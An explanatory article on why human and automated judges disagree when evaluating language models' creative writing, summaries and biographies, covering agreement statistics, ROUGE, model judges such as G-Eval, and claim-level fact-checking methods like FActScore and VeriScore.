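# Evaluating language models on creative writing and factual summaries: why human and automated judgements disagree

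## Kinds of quality, kinds of judge, and how agreement is measured

Open-ended text is writing for which many different answers can be good, such as a story, a historical overview, a long summary or a research report. Language models, which are programs trained on large collections of text to produce more text, now write all of these. Developers want to know which model writes them better and whether a new version has improved. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a story has no correct answer to check against, so evaluating it depends on the judgement of people, a formula or another language model. These judges often disagree about the same text. They may be assessing different qualities, one may be erratic, or one may have a systematic bias that the other lacks.

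### What "good" can mean

One prompt asks for a 300-word overview of the Great Fire of London for a reader who knows nothing about it. Another asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for someone else.

An overview must first be accurate. The Great Fire of London broke out in September 1666, and a text that dates it to 1665 is wrong however well it reads. One measure of accuracy is factual precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports. High precision is easy to achieve on its own. Ten true sentences about the bakery in Pudding Lane where the fire began would have perfect precision, but they would omit the loss of St Paul's Cathedral, the mobs that attacked foreigners and the rebuilding in brick. Coverage, or factual recall, is the share of the facts a text should include that it does include. Somebody has to decide which facts those are,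 so two historians who agree on every date may still disagree about coverage.

Both texts need fluency and coherence. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes a common division in which fluency is the quality of individual sentences and coherence is the flow of the whole text. Coherence requires more of the story than of the overview, because a letter that the keeper burns on the second page cannot be on his table at the end.

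A story can have both and still be dull. The remaining qualities, originality and interest, are defined more loosely. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), which describes an automatic method for evaluating text, defines coherence as logical consistency and surprise as the unexpectedness of the ending, but deliberately keeps its definition of engagement simple because engagement is so subjective. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines originality by the statistical rarity of the approach. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a list of questions about a story that *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reprints, includes one on whether an average reader will get a unique and original idea from the story. The lighthouse story told backwards by a gull would be rare, but it might not give any reader such an idea.

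Researchers also name these qualities inconsistently. The Torrance questions on "fluency" include whether the ending feels earned, which most researchers would count under coherence. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count by Howcroft and colleagues, who found that 165 papers rated generated text on 204 named dimensions, which came down to 71 distinct criteria. Some judges therefore disagree because they are answering different questions.

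### Who judges, and in what form

An expert reader is trained in the kind of writing being judged (a historian for the overview, an editor for the story), and a general reader is not. The two can disagree even when both read carefully.

The most common formulas are overlap metrics, such as ROUGE, which score a text by how many words or word sequences it shares with a reference, a text written or chosen as an example of a good answer. They cost little to run and give the same result every time. But if the reference contains "the fire began in a bakery in Pudding Lane", the false sentence "the fire began in a brewery in Pudding Lane" overlaps with it almost completely. A correct sentence that uses different words overlaps very little.

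A model judge is a language model that receives the original prompt, the text to be judged and some instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. The instructions may include a rubric, a written list of criteria to apply one by one. The method is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). The paper gave scalability and the ability to explain verdicts as the method's two advantages over human judges.

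Model judges have quickly become common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. Model judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while evaluation by people fell from 51% to 43%. Of the 679 papers that used a model judge, only 254 compared its judgements with people's.

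Judges can score texts, compare them in pairs or rank them. Scoring lets a judge take each text alone, but one reader may give a six where another gives an eight to a text they think equally good. A pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two texts, avoids that problem but doesn't show whether both are bad. Ranking puts a whole set in order, which quickly becomes laborious. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) asked readers to order 39 continuations of the same opening, a set that contains 741 pairs. Researchers also convert one form of judgement into another, either by averaging scores to rank the systems (the models or programs that wrote the texts) or by feeding pairwise results into the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses.

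### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a formula or a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which is called meta-evaluation. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two judges give the same verdict. But two judges who ignored the texts would still agree quite often by chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose two readers sort 100 stories into good and bad and give the same verdict on 70. Each of them calls 50 stories good. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "good" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the stories and "bad" on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is the achieved improvement over chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

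κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed labels that many papers still use: 0.21–0.40 is "fair", 0.41–0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial". They gave no evidence for the cut-offs. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha serve a similar purpose when there are more than two judges.

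Kappa can be low even when percentage agreement is high. If the two readers each call 90 of the 100 stories good and agree on 84, chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. They agree more often than before, but nearly all of that agreement arises because both say "good" most of the time. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern with three model judges, which agreed on a high percentage of items for one category of label but had low kappas because the labels were so unevenly distributed.

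Scores and rankings call for a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The Pearson correlation works on the scores themselves. The two rank correlations use only the order. For Kendall's tau, one takes every pair of items, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's rho starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each item. With n items and no ties,

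ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a reader ranks five stories in the order A, B, C, D, E, a judge who swaps B and C reverses one of the ten pairs, which gives a tau of (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 and a rho of 0.9. A judge who moves E from last place to first reverses four pairs, and tau drops to 0.2. Rho drops further, to 0, because it squares each story's change in rank, and E moved four places. All three correlations ignore a constant difference in level, so a judge who gave every story two points more than the reader did would still have a correlation of 1.

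### What agreement between people allows

Disagreement among readers limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose that for every pair of stories, four in five readers prefer the same one. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match a randomly chosen reader on 80% of pairs, and no judge could do better. A reported agreement of 75% would then be close to the best possible result, even though it is well below 100%.

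In the same example, two readers drawn at random agree 68% of the time, because both side with the majority 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both side with the minority 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A model judge exactly as good as one ordinary reader would agree with the majority verdict 80% of the time. Comparing this 80% with the readers' 68% would wrongly suggest that the model outperforms people, when the gap arises only because the model was compared with the majority and the readers with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by holding out each human rater in turn and scoring both that rater and the model against the combined verdict of the others. On three sets of ratings from software engineering, the model judges that had done best in the original studies scored below this human baseline overall.

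For correlations the limit has a formula. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the highest correlation that a perfect judge can reach with the average of n readers:

ρ_max = √( V / (V + σ²/n) )

V is the variance of true quality across the texts, and σ² is the average variance of single readers' ratings around that quality. If they are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 with one reader per text, 0.89 with four and 0.97 with sixteen. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate such a ceiling from the ratings themselves when raters disagree more on some items than on others.

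The formula assumes that all readers perceive the same true quality, with some error. When groups of readers want different things, a panel can be consistent and still be unsuited to the purpose. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one model judge's scores with two panels' ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. Each panel was consistent within itself. The result doesn't establish which panel was right, but it shows that a judge's "agreement with humans" can't be interpreted without knowing which humans it was compared with.

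### Random error and systematic bias

Random error pushes verdicts in different directions, so it tends to average out. If a judge's scores for single stories typically miss by one point, in either direction, the average over 100 stories will typically miss by about a tenth of a point, and the average over 10,000 by about a hundredth. Systematic bias pushes verdicts the same way each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. If a judge adds half a point to every long story, its average over 10,000 long stories will still be about half a point too high.

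The 2023 paper on model judges described three biases: towards answers in certain positions in the prompt, towards longer answers, and towards answers the judge itself had written. The last is now usually called self-preference. A judge that is equally generous to all stories still ranks them in the same order, but a bias that favours one system's texts over another's can change the ranking.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, use this distinction to compare people, whom they treat as unbiased but noisy, with formulas, which they treat as biased but steady. A formula with a small bias can therefore pick the better of two systems more reliably than a handful of human judgements can, and they found that some formulas did so in machine translation. In summarisation, bias accounted for nearly all of the formulas' errors. However, Wei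 and Jia define true quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements, which makes people unbiased by definition. If length sways readers in general, its effect is counted as part of quality.

### Single texts and whole systems

Instance-level agreement is agreement on individual texts, and system-level agreement is agreement on the ranking of the systems that wrote them. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. For the instance level, one correlates the two judges' scores for the different systems' answers to each prompt, then averages these correlations over all prompts. For the system level, one averages each judge's scores for each system over all prompts, then correlates the two judges' averages. The order matters a good deal because averaging scores before correlating them reduces random error.

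Suppose systems A and B each write a story for the same 100 prompts, and readers prefer A's story 70 times. One model judge makes random errors, reversing the readers' verdict on 30% of the pairs regardless of which system won. It will pick A about 58 times, 49 where the readers chose A and 9 where they chose B. Another judge prefers long stories, and B writes long ones. This judge agrees with the readers wherever they chose B, but also picks B in 30 of the 70 pairs where they chose A.

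| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Verdicts unlike the readers' | Kappa with readers | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 70 | 30 | – | – | A |
| Judge with random error | 58 | 42 | 30 | 0.36 | A |
| Judge with length bias | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0.44 | B |

Both judges are wrong about 30 stories in 100, but the one with the higher kappa gets the ranking backwards. The erratic judge has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of failing to put A ahead with 100 prompts, and almost no chance of failing with 1,000. Adding prompts makes the judge with the length bias more likely to produce the wrong ranking.

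Real judges show both patterns. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of open-ended question answering, a model judge's scores correlated with human scores at above 0.95 for whole systems under most conditions, but at about 0.6 to 0.8 for single answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of chat answers on which users had already voted. Kappa with the votes was low for all five, between 0.05 and 0.30. This must be partly because each pair had only one user's vote, which is a noisy standard for any judge. Yet the Kendall correlation with the users' ranking of nine systems ranged from 0.17 (15 of 36 pairs of systems misordered) to 0.89 (2 misordered). The two judges with the best rankings needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the users' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear gap between them. The worst judge failed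 on 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts.

A second opinion helps only if the second judge has different biases. Ten judges that all favour long stories would all pick B. Han and Kim looked for shared biases in three of their models, each from a different company. When all three picked a winner, they all contradicted the user's vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with users were independent. A shared bias could explain the difference. Some users could also have voted for answers that most readers would consider worse, which would lead three sound judges to contradict them together. One vote per pair is too little to tell which explanation is right.

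## Summaries of news and books: word overlap and faithfulness

Unlike a story, a summary has a source text that a judge can check it against. For many years, though, researchers scored summaries mainly by comparing them with other summaries. They usually used ROUGE, an overlap metric from 2004. It was still the default when Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) tested it and other metrics against human ratings in *SummEval*.

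### How ROUGE scores a summary

The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts how many words of a reference summary also occur in the new summary. A word that occurs twice in the reference counts twice only if the new summary also has it twice. Dividing the count by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the new summary gives precision. Papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

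Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the budget". The table scores a false summary and a correct paraphrase against it.

| New summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the budget | No | 4/5 | 2/4 | 4/5 |
| Councillors voted the spending plan down | Yes | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1/5 |

ROUGE-2 penalises the wrong verb more heavily, but it gives the paraphrase a score of zero. Adding more references helps somewhat, because one of them may use the paraphrase's words. *References Matter* (2025) cites work in which extra references, written by language models, brought existing metrics closer to human judgements. Extra references would not lower the false sentence's score, since it would still match the first reference.

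BLEU, an overlap metric from machine translation, focuses on precision and penalises texts that are too short. METEOR, another overlap metric, also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore, an embedding metric, uses a language model called BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "spending plan" can partly match "budget". But "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar contexts, so their numbers may be similar too, and the false summary may still score well.

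### Metrics against expert and crowd ratings

Fabbri and colleagues collected human ratings of summaries that 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 produced for 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency, relevance (the choice of important content) and consistency. Consistency here means faithfulness. A summary is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, even if the source is wrong.

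The experts' and crowdworkers' average ratings had a correlation close to zero. Crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four qualities. For a summary that had its facts right but contained the phrase "camera camera camera", the experts gave 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave 3.2 and 2.8. The experts did not agree well with each other at first either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49, and it reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they reviewed their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. Some of that rise may have come from experts moving their scores towards their colleagues' scores.

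Fabbri and colleagues then compared the metrics with the experts' ratings at the system level. ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 for coherence, 0.41 for relevance, 0.52 for fluency and 0.53 for consistency. A correlation of 0.41 means that the metric ranked about 30% of the pairs of systems in the opposite order from the experts. ROUGE-L had lower correlations for all four qualities, and the correlations for BERTScore's F1 version ranged from 0.04 for consistency to 0.43 for relevance.

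ROUGE-1 did best on consistency, which is odd given the council example. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the systems copied heavily from the article, and a copied sentence is nearly always faithful. The average length of the copied passages, which is measured without a reference, correlated with consistency at 0.65, higher than all but two of the metrics. The metrics' scores may therefore have reflected copying, which would make them a poor guide to a system that writes in its own words.

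### GPT-3 and the quality of references

OpenAI's GPT-3 could write a summary from an instruction alone, without training on a newspaper's own summaries. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared it with BRIO, a model trained to imitate reference summaries, and T0, a model trained on many tasks, with some of the same summaries in its training data. They collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. For each article, three readers picked the best and worst of the three summaries, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

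GPT-3's summary was voted best by a majority for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO's. But BRIO scored higher on the automated metrics. Its ROUGE-L score was 31.4 on older CNN articles and 41.0 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, compared with 24.7 and 20.6 for GPT-3. BRIO's BERTScore was also higher on both.

The votes and the metric scores come from different articles, so the study doesn't show that ROUGE scores were misleading for the summaries people read. The readers were also less united than the percentages suggest, since all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3's summaries were longer, at roughly 68 words to BRIO's 58 for CNN, which may have won it some votes. Still, the 20-point gap on XSum is far larger than the 5 points that researchers had previously taken as a sign of a real difference.

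The most likely reason for the reversal is that ROUGE measures resemblance to the reference summaries, and BRIO had learned to write summaries like them. T0's scores fit this explanation. It outscored GPT-3 on three of the four collections that Goyal and colleagues used, but not on Newsroom, the only one whose summaries were not in its training data.

Resembling the references doesn't make a summary good, because nobody wrote them to serve as model summaries. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, they are the bullet points that accompanied the article. In XSum, they are the article's opening, which XSum's makers cut off and treated as a summary of the rest, so a reference can contain facts that the remaining text doesn't support.

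Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowdworkers rate these references alongside summaries by ten language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the XSum references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness, and the best version of GPT-3 averaged 0.97. When Zhang and colleagues gave that model five references as examples, its score fell to 0.77. ROUGE-L's system-level correlation with faithfulness was −0.27 on XSum and 0.54 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, which had better references.

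They then paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the new summaries 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with 0.64 for the old references across both collections. On XSum, ROUGE-L had a much more positive correlation with faithfulness when it was recomputed with the freelancers' summaries as references. The test was small, but it suggests that ROUGE-L's apparent failings were partly due to poor reference summaries.

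However, good references did not settle which summaries were better. Six readers compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by GPT-3, without knowing which was which. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.07, barely above chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since the same readers agreed moderately well (0.32) on which summary contained more facts, and each had a stable preference for either the freelancers or GPT-3. One reader had also written some of the freelance summaries, largely in fresh wording, and still preferred GPT-3's more heavily copied ones 57% of the time. The even split was an average over readers with different tastes, so even a better metric could not have predicted a verdict common to all of them.

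### Counting content units

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the disagreement by asking readers narrower questions. An annotator first breaks a reference summary into atomic content units, each holding one fact. The reference "The council rejected the budget on Tuesday after a six-hour debate" contains four: the council rejected the budget, it did so on Tuesday, a debate came first, and the debate lasted six hours. Crowdworkers then decide whether a new summary contains each fact. "Councillors voted the spending plan down on Tuesday" contains two of the four and scores 0.5. "The council approved the budget" contains none. The method corrects both of ROUGE's errors in the council example, because people do the matching and can recognise a paraphrase.

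A long summary can collect units simply by including more, so a second version of the score carries a penalty:

normalised score = (units found / all units) × exp( min(0, (1 − s/r) / α) )

Here s and r are the word counts of the summary and the reference. The penalty applies only when the summary is longer than the reference, and the researchers set α so that the score no longer rose with length. The crowdworkers agreed closely on the units, with an alpha of 0.75.

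The researchers also had crowdworkers score the same summaries in three looser ways: without seeing the article, with the article, and by similarity to the reference. The table gives the results for four models and for the references. The first three columns are scores from 1 to 5, and the last is the share of content units found.

| | Without the article | With the article | Against the reference | Content units |
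|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

Human judges rank GPT-3 first in two columns and last in the other two. Human judgements of GPT-3 therefore vary with the question asked, as well as differing from its ROUGE scores.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues are suspicious of the first two columns. Across 12 older systems, scores given with the article correlated at 0.93 with scores given without it, and at 0.88 with the length of the summary. If seeing the article makes almost no difference, readers may be rating the prose, or how informative the summary looks, and paying little attention to how well it represents the article. But length can't fully explain the scores, because GPT-3's and BART's summaries both averaged 69.5 words and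 readers still scored GPT-3 higher.

The last two columns have a different weakness, which is that they measure a summary against the bullet points that readers liked least. Two people can agree perfectly that a summary lacks a fact even if the fact didn't belong there. High agreement makes content units a dependable measure of how much of the reference a summary covers, but it doesn't show that the reference contains the right facts.

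### What G-Eval's correlation means

Model judges were meant to score summaries without references. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became one of the best-known ways to prompt them. The prompt first describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence, in the words that SummEval's human raters had used. The model then writes its own list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. Finally, it receives the article, the summary and these steps, and fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5.

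Models tend to give the same whole number to many summaries, which produces ties. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers ran the prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. Twelve 3s, seven 4s and one 2, for example, would give the summary a score of 3.3.

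With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval agreed with the expert ratings in SummEval better than the other methods tested, though its lead over UniEval, a smaller model built for evaluation, was modest. G-Eval's scores had a reported average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the expert ratings, although the figures for the four qualities, which run from 0.51 to 0.58, average 0.54. The correlation was 0.47 for UniEval, 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.19 for ROUGE-1.

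The 0.51 figure measures how similarly G-Eval and the experts ordered single summaries, not how often they agreed. The matching Kendall correlation, 0.42, means that they put roughly 71% of pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. The figure doesn't show how close G-Eval came to the best possible result, which depends on how reliable the experts' own averages were. It was also measured on summaries by systems from 2017 to 2019, whose weaknesses, such as repeated words and muddled pronouns, are easier to spot than the differences between two competent summaries.

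A metric's correlation with human judgements depends on which human standard is used. In a later version of their paper, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared G-Eval and ROUGE-1 with the content-unit scores on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For single summaries, the Kendall correlation was 0.27 for G-Eval and 0.47 for ROUGE-1. For whole systems, the two were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.79. The comparison favours ROUGE because the content units come from the same references that it matches words against.

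Liu, Iter and colleagues also ran G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, on the summaries by Zhang's freelancers and a version of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when readers had preferred the freelancers'. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggest that either the readers agreed so little that their preferences were a weak standard, or GPT-4 favoured writing that met criteria it shared with a related model. Low agreement can explain why GPT-4's scores did not match the readers' preferences, but not why it favoured GPT-3.5's summaries regardless of which the readers had preferred, when the readers as a whole were evenly split.

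### Book summaries and their readers

Anyone can check a summary of a news article in a few minutes, but checking a summary of a novel requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels for pleasure. The novels all dated from 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them or on other people's summaries of them.

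Five models summarised every book, and GPT-4 divided the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. Each book and its five summaries took them about 11 hours. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best, with 91% of its claims faithful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both had 78%, GPT-3.5 had 72% and the open model Mixtral had 69%.

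Refuting half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning. One summary said that a character's father pressured him to join the family business. No sentence in the novel directly contradicts this, but the reader pointed out that the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Some claims depended on interpretation, such as whether a character really tries to confront his past. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes a separate "Ambiguous" label for sentences that are faithful on one reading and not on another, which would keep such cases from counting as errors in the summary or by the judge.

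Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the readers. They used seven of the shorter books and only the clear cases, 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. The models judged one claim at a time, with different amounts of evidence.

| Judge and evidence | F1 on faithful claims | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the readers' quotations | 0.68 | 0.26 |
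| GPT-4 Turbo, passages found by a search program | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the whole book | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus, the whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look because so few claims were unfaithful. A judge that called every claim faithful would score 0.95 there without finding any errors. The right-hand column measures how well the judge does its job of finding unfaithful claims. A judge would get an F1 of 0.58 by catching 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagging 29 faithful ones.

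Claims were checked more accurately when more of the book was provided, and the readers' own quotations were not enough. A short quotation often makes sense only to someone who knows what happened before it, and the evidence for a claim about a theme or style may be the entire novel, which one reader said would be the proper citation. By contrast, a single passage is often enough to check a claim against an encyclopedia article or web page.

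Both judges are models from early 2024 that their makers have since replaced, so the scores don't show how well a current model would check a novel. True claims outnumber false ones, and this imbalance will grow as summaries improve. When only a few claims in every hundred are wrong, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of the true claims will raise more false alarms than it catches errors.

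### Omissions and emphasis

Checking a summary claim by claim can't detect omissions, however good the judge is. *Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a typical prompt, in which the judge receives the source document and one sentence of the summary, and must decide whether the source directly supports every factual claim in that sentence. An event that the summary leaves out appears in no sentence, so the judge never assesses it. Suppose the mayor in a detective novel confesses to a murder in chapter ten, and chapter thirty reveals that he was protecting his daughter. The sentence "The mayor confesses to the murder" would pass this check, even though a summary that stopped there would badly mislead readers.

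The share of faithful claims also doesn't measure emphasis, because whether a summary dwells too long on the last chapter depends on the whole summary. The readers in FABLES noted both omissions and misplaced emphasis in their general comments on each summary. They complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, despite its high share of faithful claims. They made the same complaint about 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's, though the two models had almost the same share of faithful claims. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the book's ending.

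To use content units, evaluators list what a summary should contain and check whether each item appears. This can catch a missing event if the event is on the list. The list for a news story can come from a 50-word reference, but two good readers of a 400-page novel might draw up quite different lists, and a theme is harder to turn into a unit than a death. Evaluators can instead show a judge the whole source and the whole summary and ask directly about coverage.

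### Summary metrics in 2026

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 metrics, including judges of this kind, on seven collections of human-rated summaries. The sources were news, social media posts, scientific papers, government reports and patents. Three fairly small open models acted as judges, alone and in combination.

Overlap metrics did reasonably well on news, where ROUGE-L reached a Kendall correlation of 0.55 on SummEval, but they failed on longer texts. BLEU's correlation with accuracy on scientific papers was −0.61, so it tended to rank the less accurate summaries higher. BERTScore had correlations of about 0.5 with accuracy on news and scientific papers, but −0.46 on government reports. SummaC, which uses a trained model to test whether the source implies each statement, was the best conventional method for judging accuracy. It reached 0.65 on SummEval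 and 0.70 on scientific papers, but had almost no correlation with people's ratings on patents.

The model judges were strongest on language, with correlations of 0.67 for coherence and 0.76 for fluency on SummEval. They also did well on coverage of patents, where the best correlation was a perfect 1.0, though it was based on only six systems. The patents are a good test of coverage because some of the older systems, including BART and Pegasus, wrote accurate summaries that left out essential parts of the invention. On long documents, however, the model judges' results were inconsistent, and some of their accuracy scores barely correlated with people's. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly mixed findings from earlier work on faithfulness. Some studies found language models about as good as people at identifying faithful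 summaries, while others found no significant relationship.

The comparison is recent, but its summaries come from GPT-3.5 and earlier systems, and its judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so they were far from the strongest models available. It gives good grounds for distrusting word overlap on long documents, but the older ratings may be of little help in assessing how well the leading models of 2026 judge each other's summaries. *References Matter* cites a 2019 finding by Peyrard that metrics which track human judgement on poor summaries diverge from one another as the summaries improve.

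## Biographies: checking facts claim by claim

A judge can check a summary against the text it summarises. When a language model writes a biography from memory, there is no such text, so the judge has to look for evidence elsewhere. One sentence often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on a sentence, let alone on the whole biography, is too coarse. Most methods therefore work on atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable fact. A program splits the text into claims, retrieves evidence for each, and labels each as supported or unsupported. The text's factual precision is the share of claims labelled supported.

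The sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1898" makes three claims: she was American, she was an aviator, and she was born on that date. The year should be 1897, so evidence supports two of the three claims, and precision is 0.67. A judge who accepted only wholly correct sentences would give this one zero.

### FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) first had people carry out these steps. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each text into claims, and other freelancers looked up every claim in the English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT and 58.3% for ChatGPT, two early OpenAI models, and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most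 obscure.

A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, so prompts it declined don't count. ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts and InstructGPT almost none. If ChatGPT mostly declined prompts about the people it would have described least accurately, that would explain part of its lead.

The score is based on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the evidence doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Even so, unsupported claims were not necessarily false. Of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI that the researchers examined, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were unsupported because the relevant pages didn't mention them, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given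 money to charity.

Min and colleagues then automated the process with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether each claim is true. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the program's score and the human score for a whole system, not the share of claims the program mislabelled. Staying below 2% also depends on picking the right version of the program for each system. A version built on the small open model LLaMA differed from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gaps were 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points.

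ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than LLaMA, but most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted, which raised its overall scores. LLaMA's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly, but someone scoring a new system can't know in advance which version's score will be more accurate.

### SAFE and VeriScore

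FActScore works less well outside biographies. It can extract a claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" without recording who "he" is, and it checks claims against Wikipedia, which doesn't cover every subject. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems with SAFE, a method that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence. The paper also introduced a measure that takes coverage into account and LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.

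Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted claims that could not be checked or did not need to be, such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also turned one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, and its relevance check sometimes discarded claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "his" with a name during extraction.

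| | Claims it checks | Evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All | Wikipedia | Not measured |
| SAFE | All, rewritten to stand alone, minus those it labels irrelevant | Several Google searches per claim | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable ones only | One Google search per claim | F1@K |

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but the test favoured VeriScore. Song and colleagues asked the raters to pick the list with the least unverifiable content. To save time and money, they also left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove unwanted claims.

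VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but 0.03 in stories, so a claim checker has almost nothing to check in a story.

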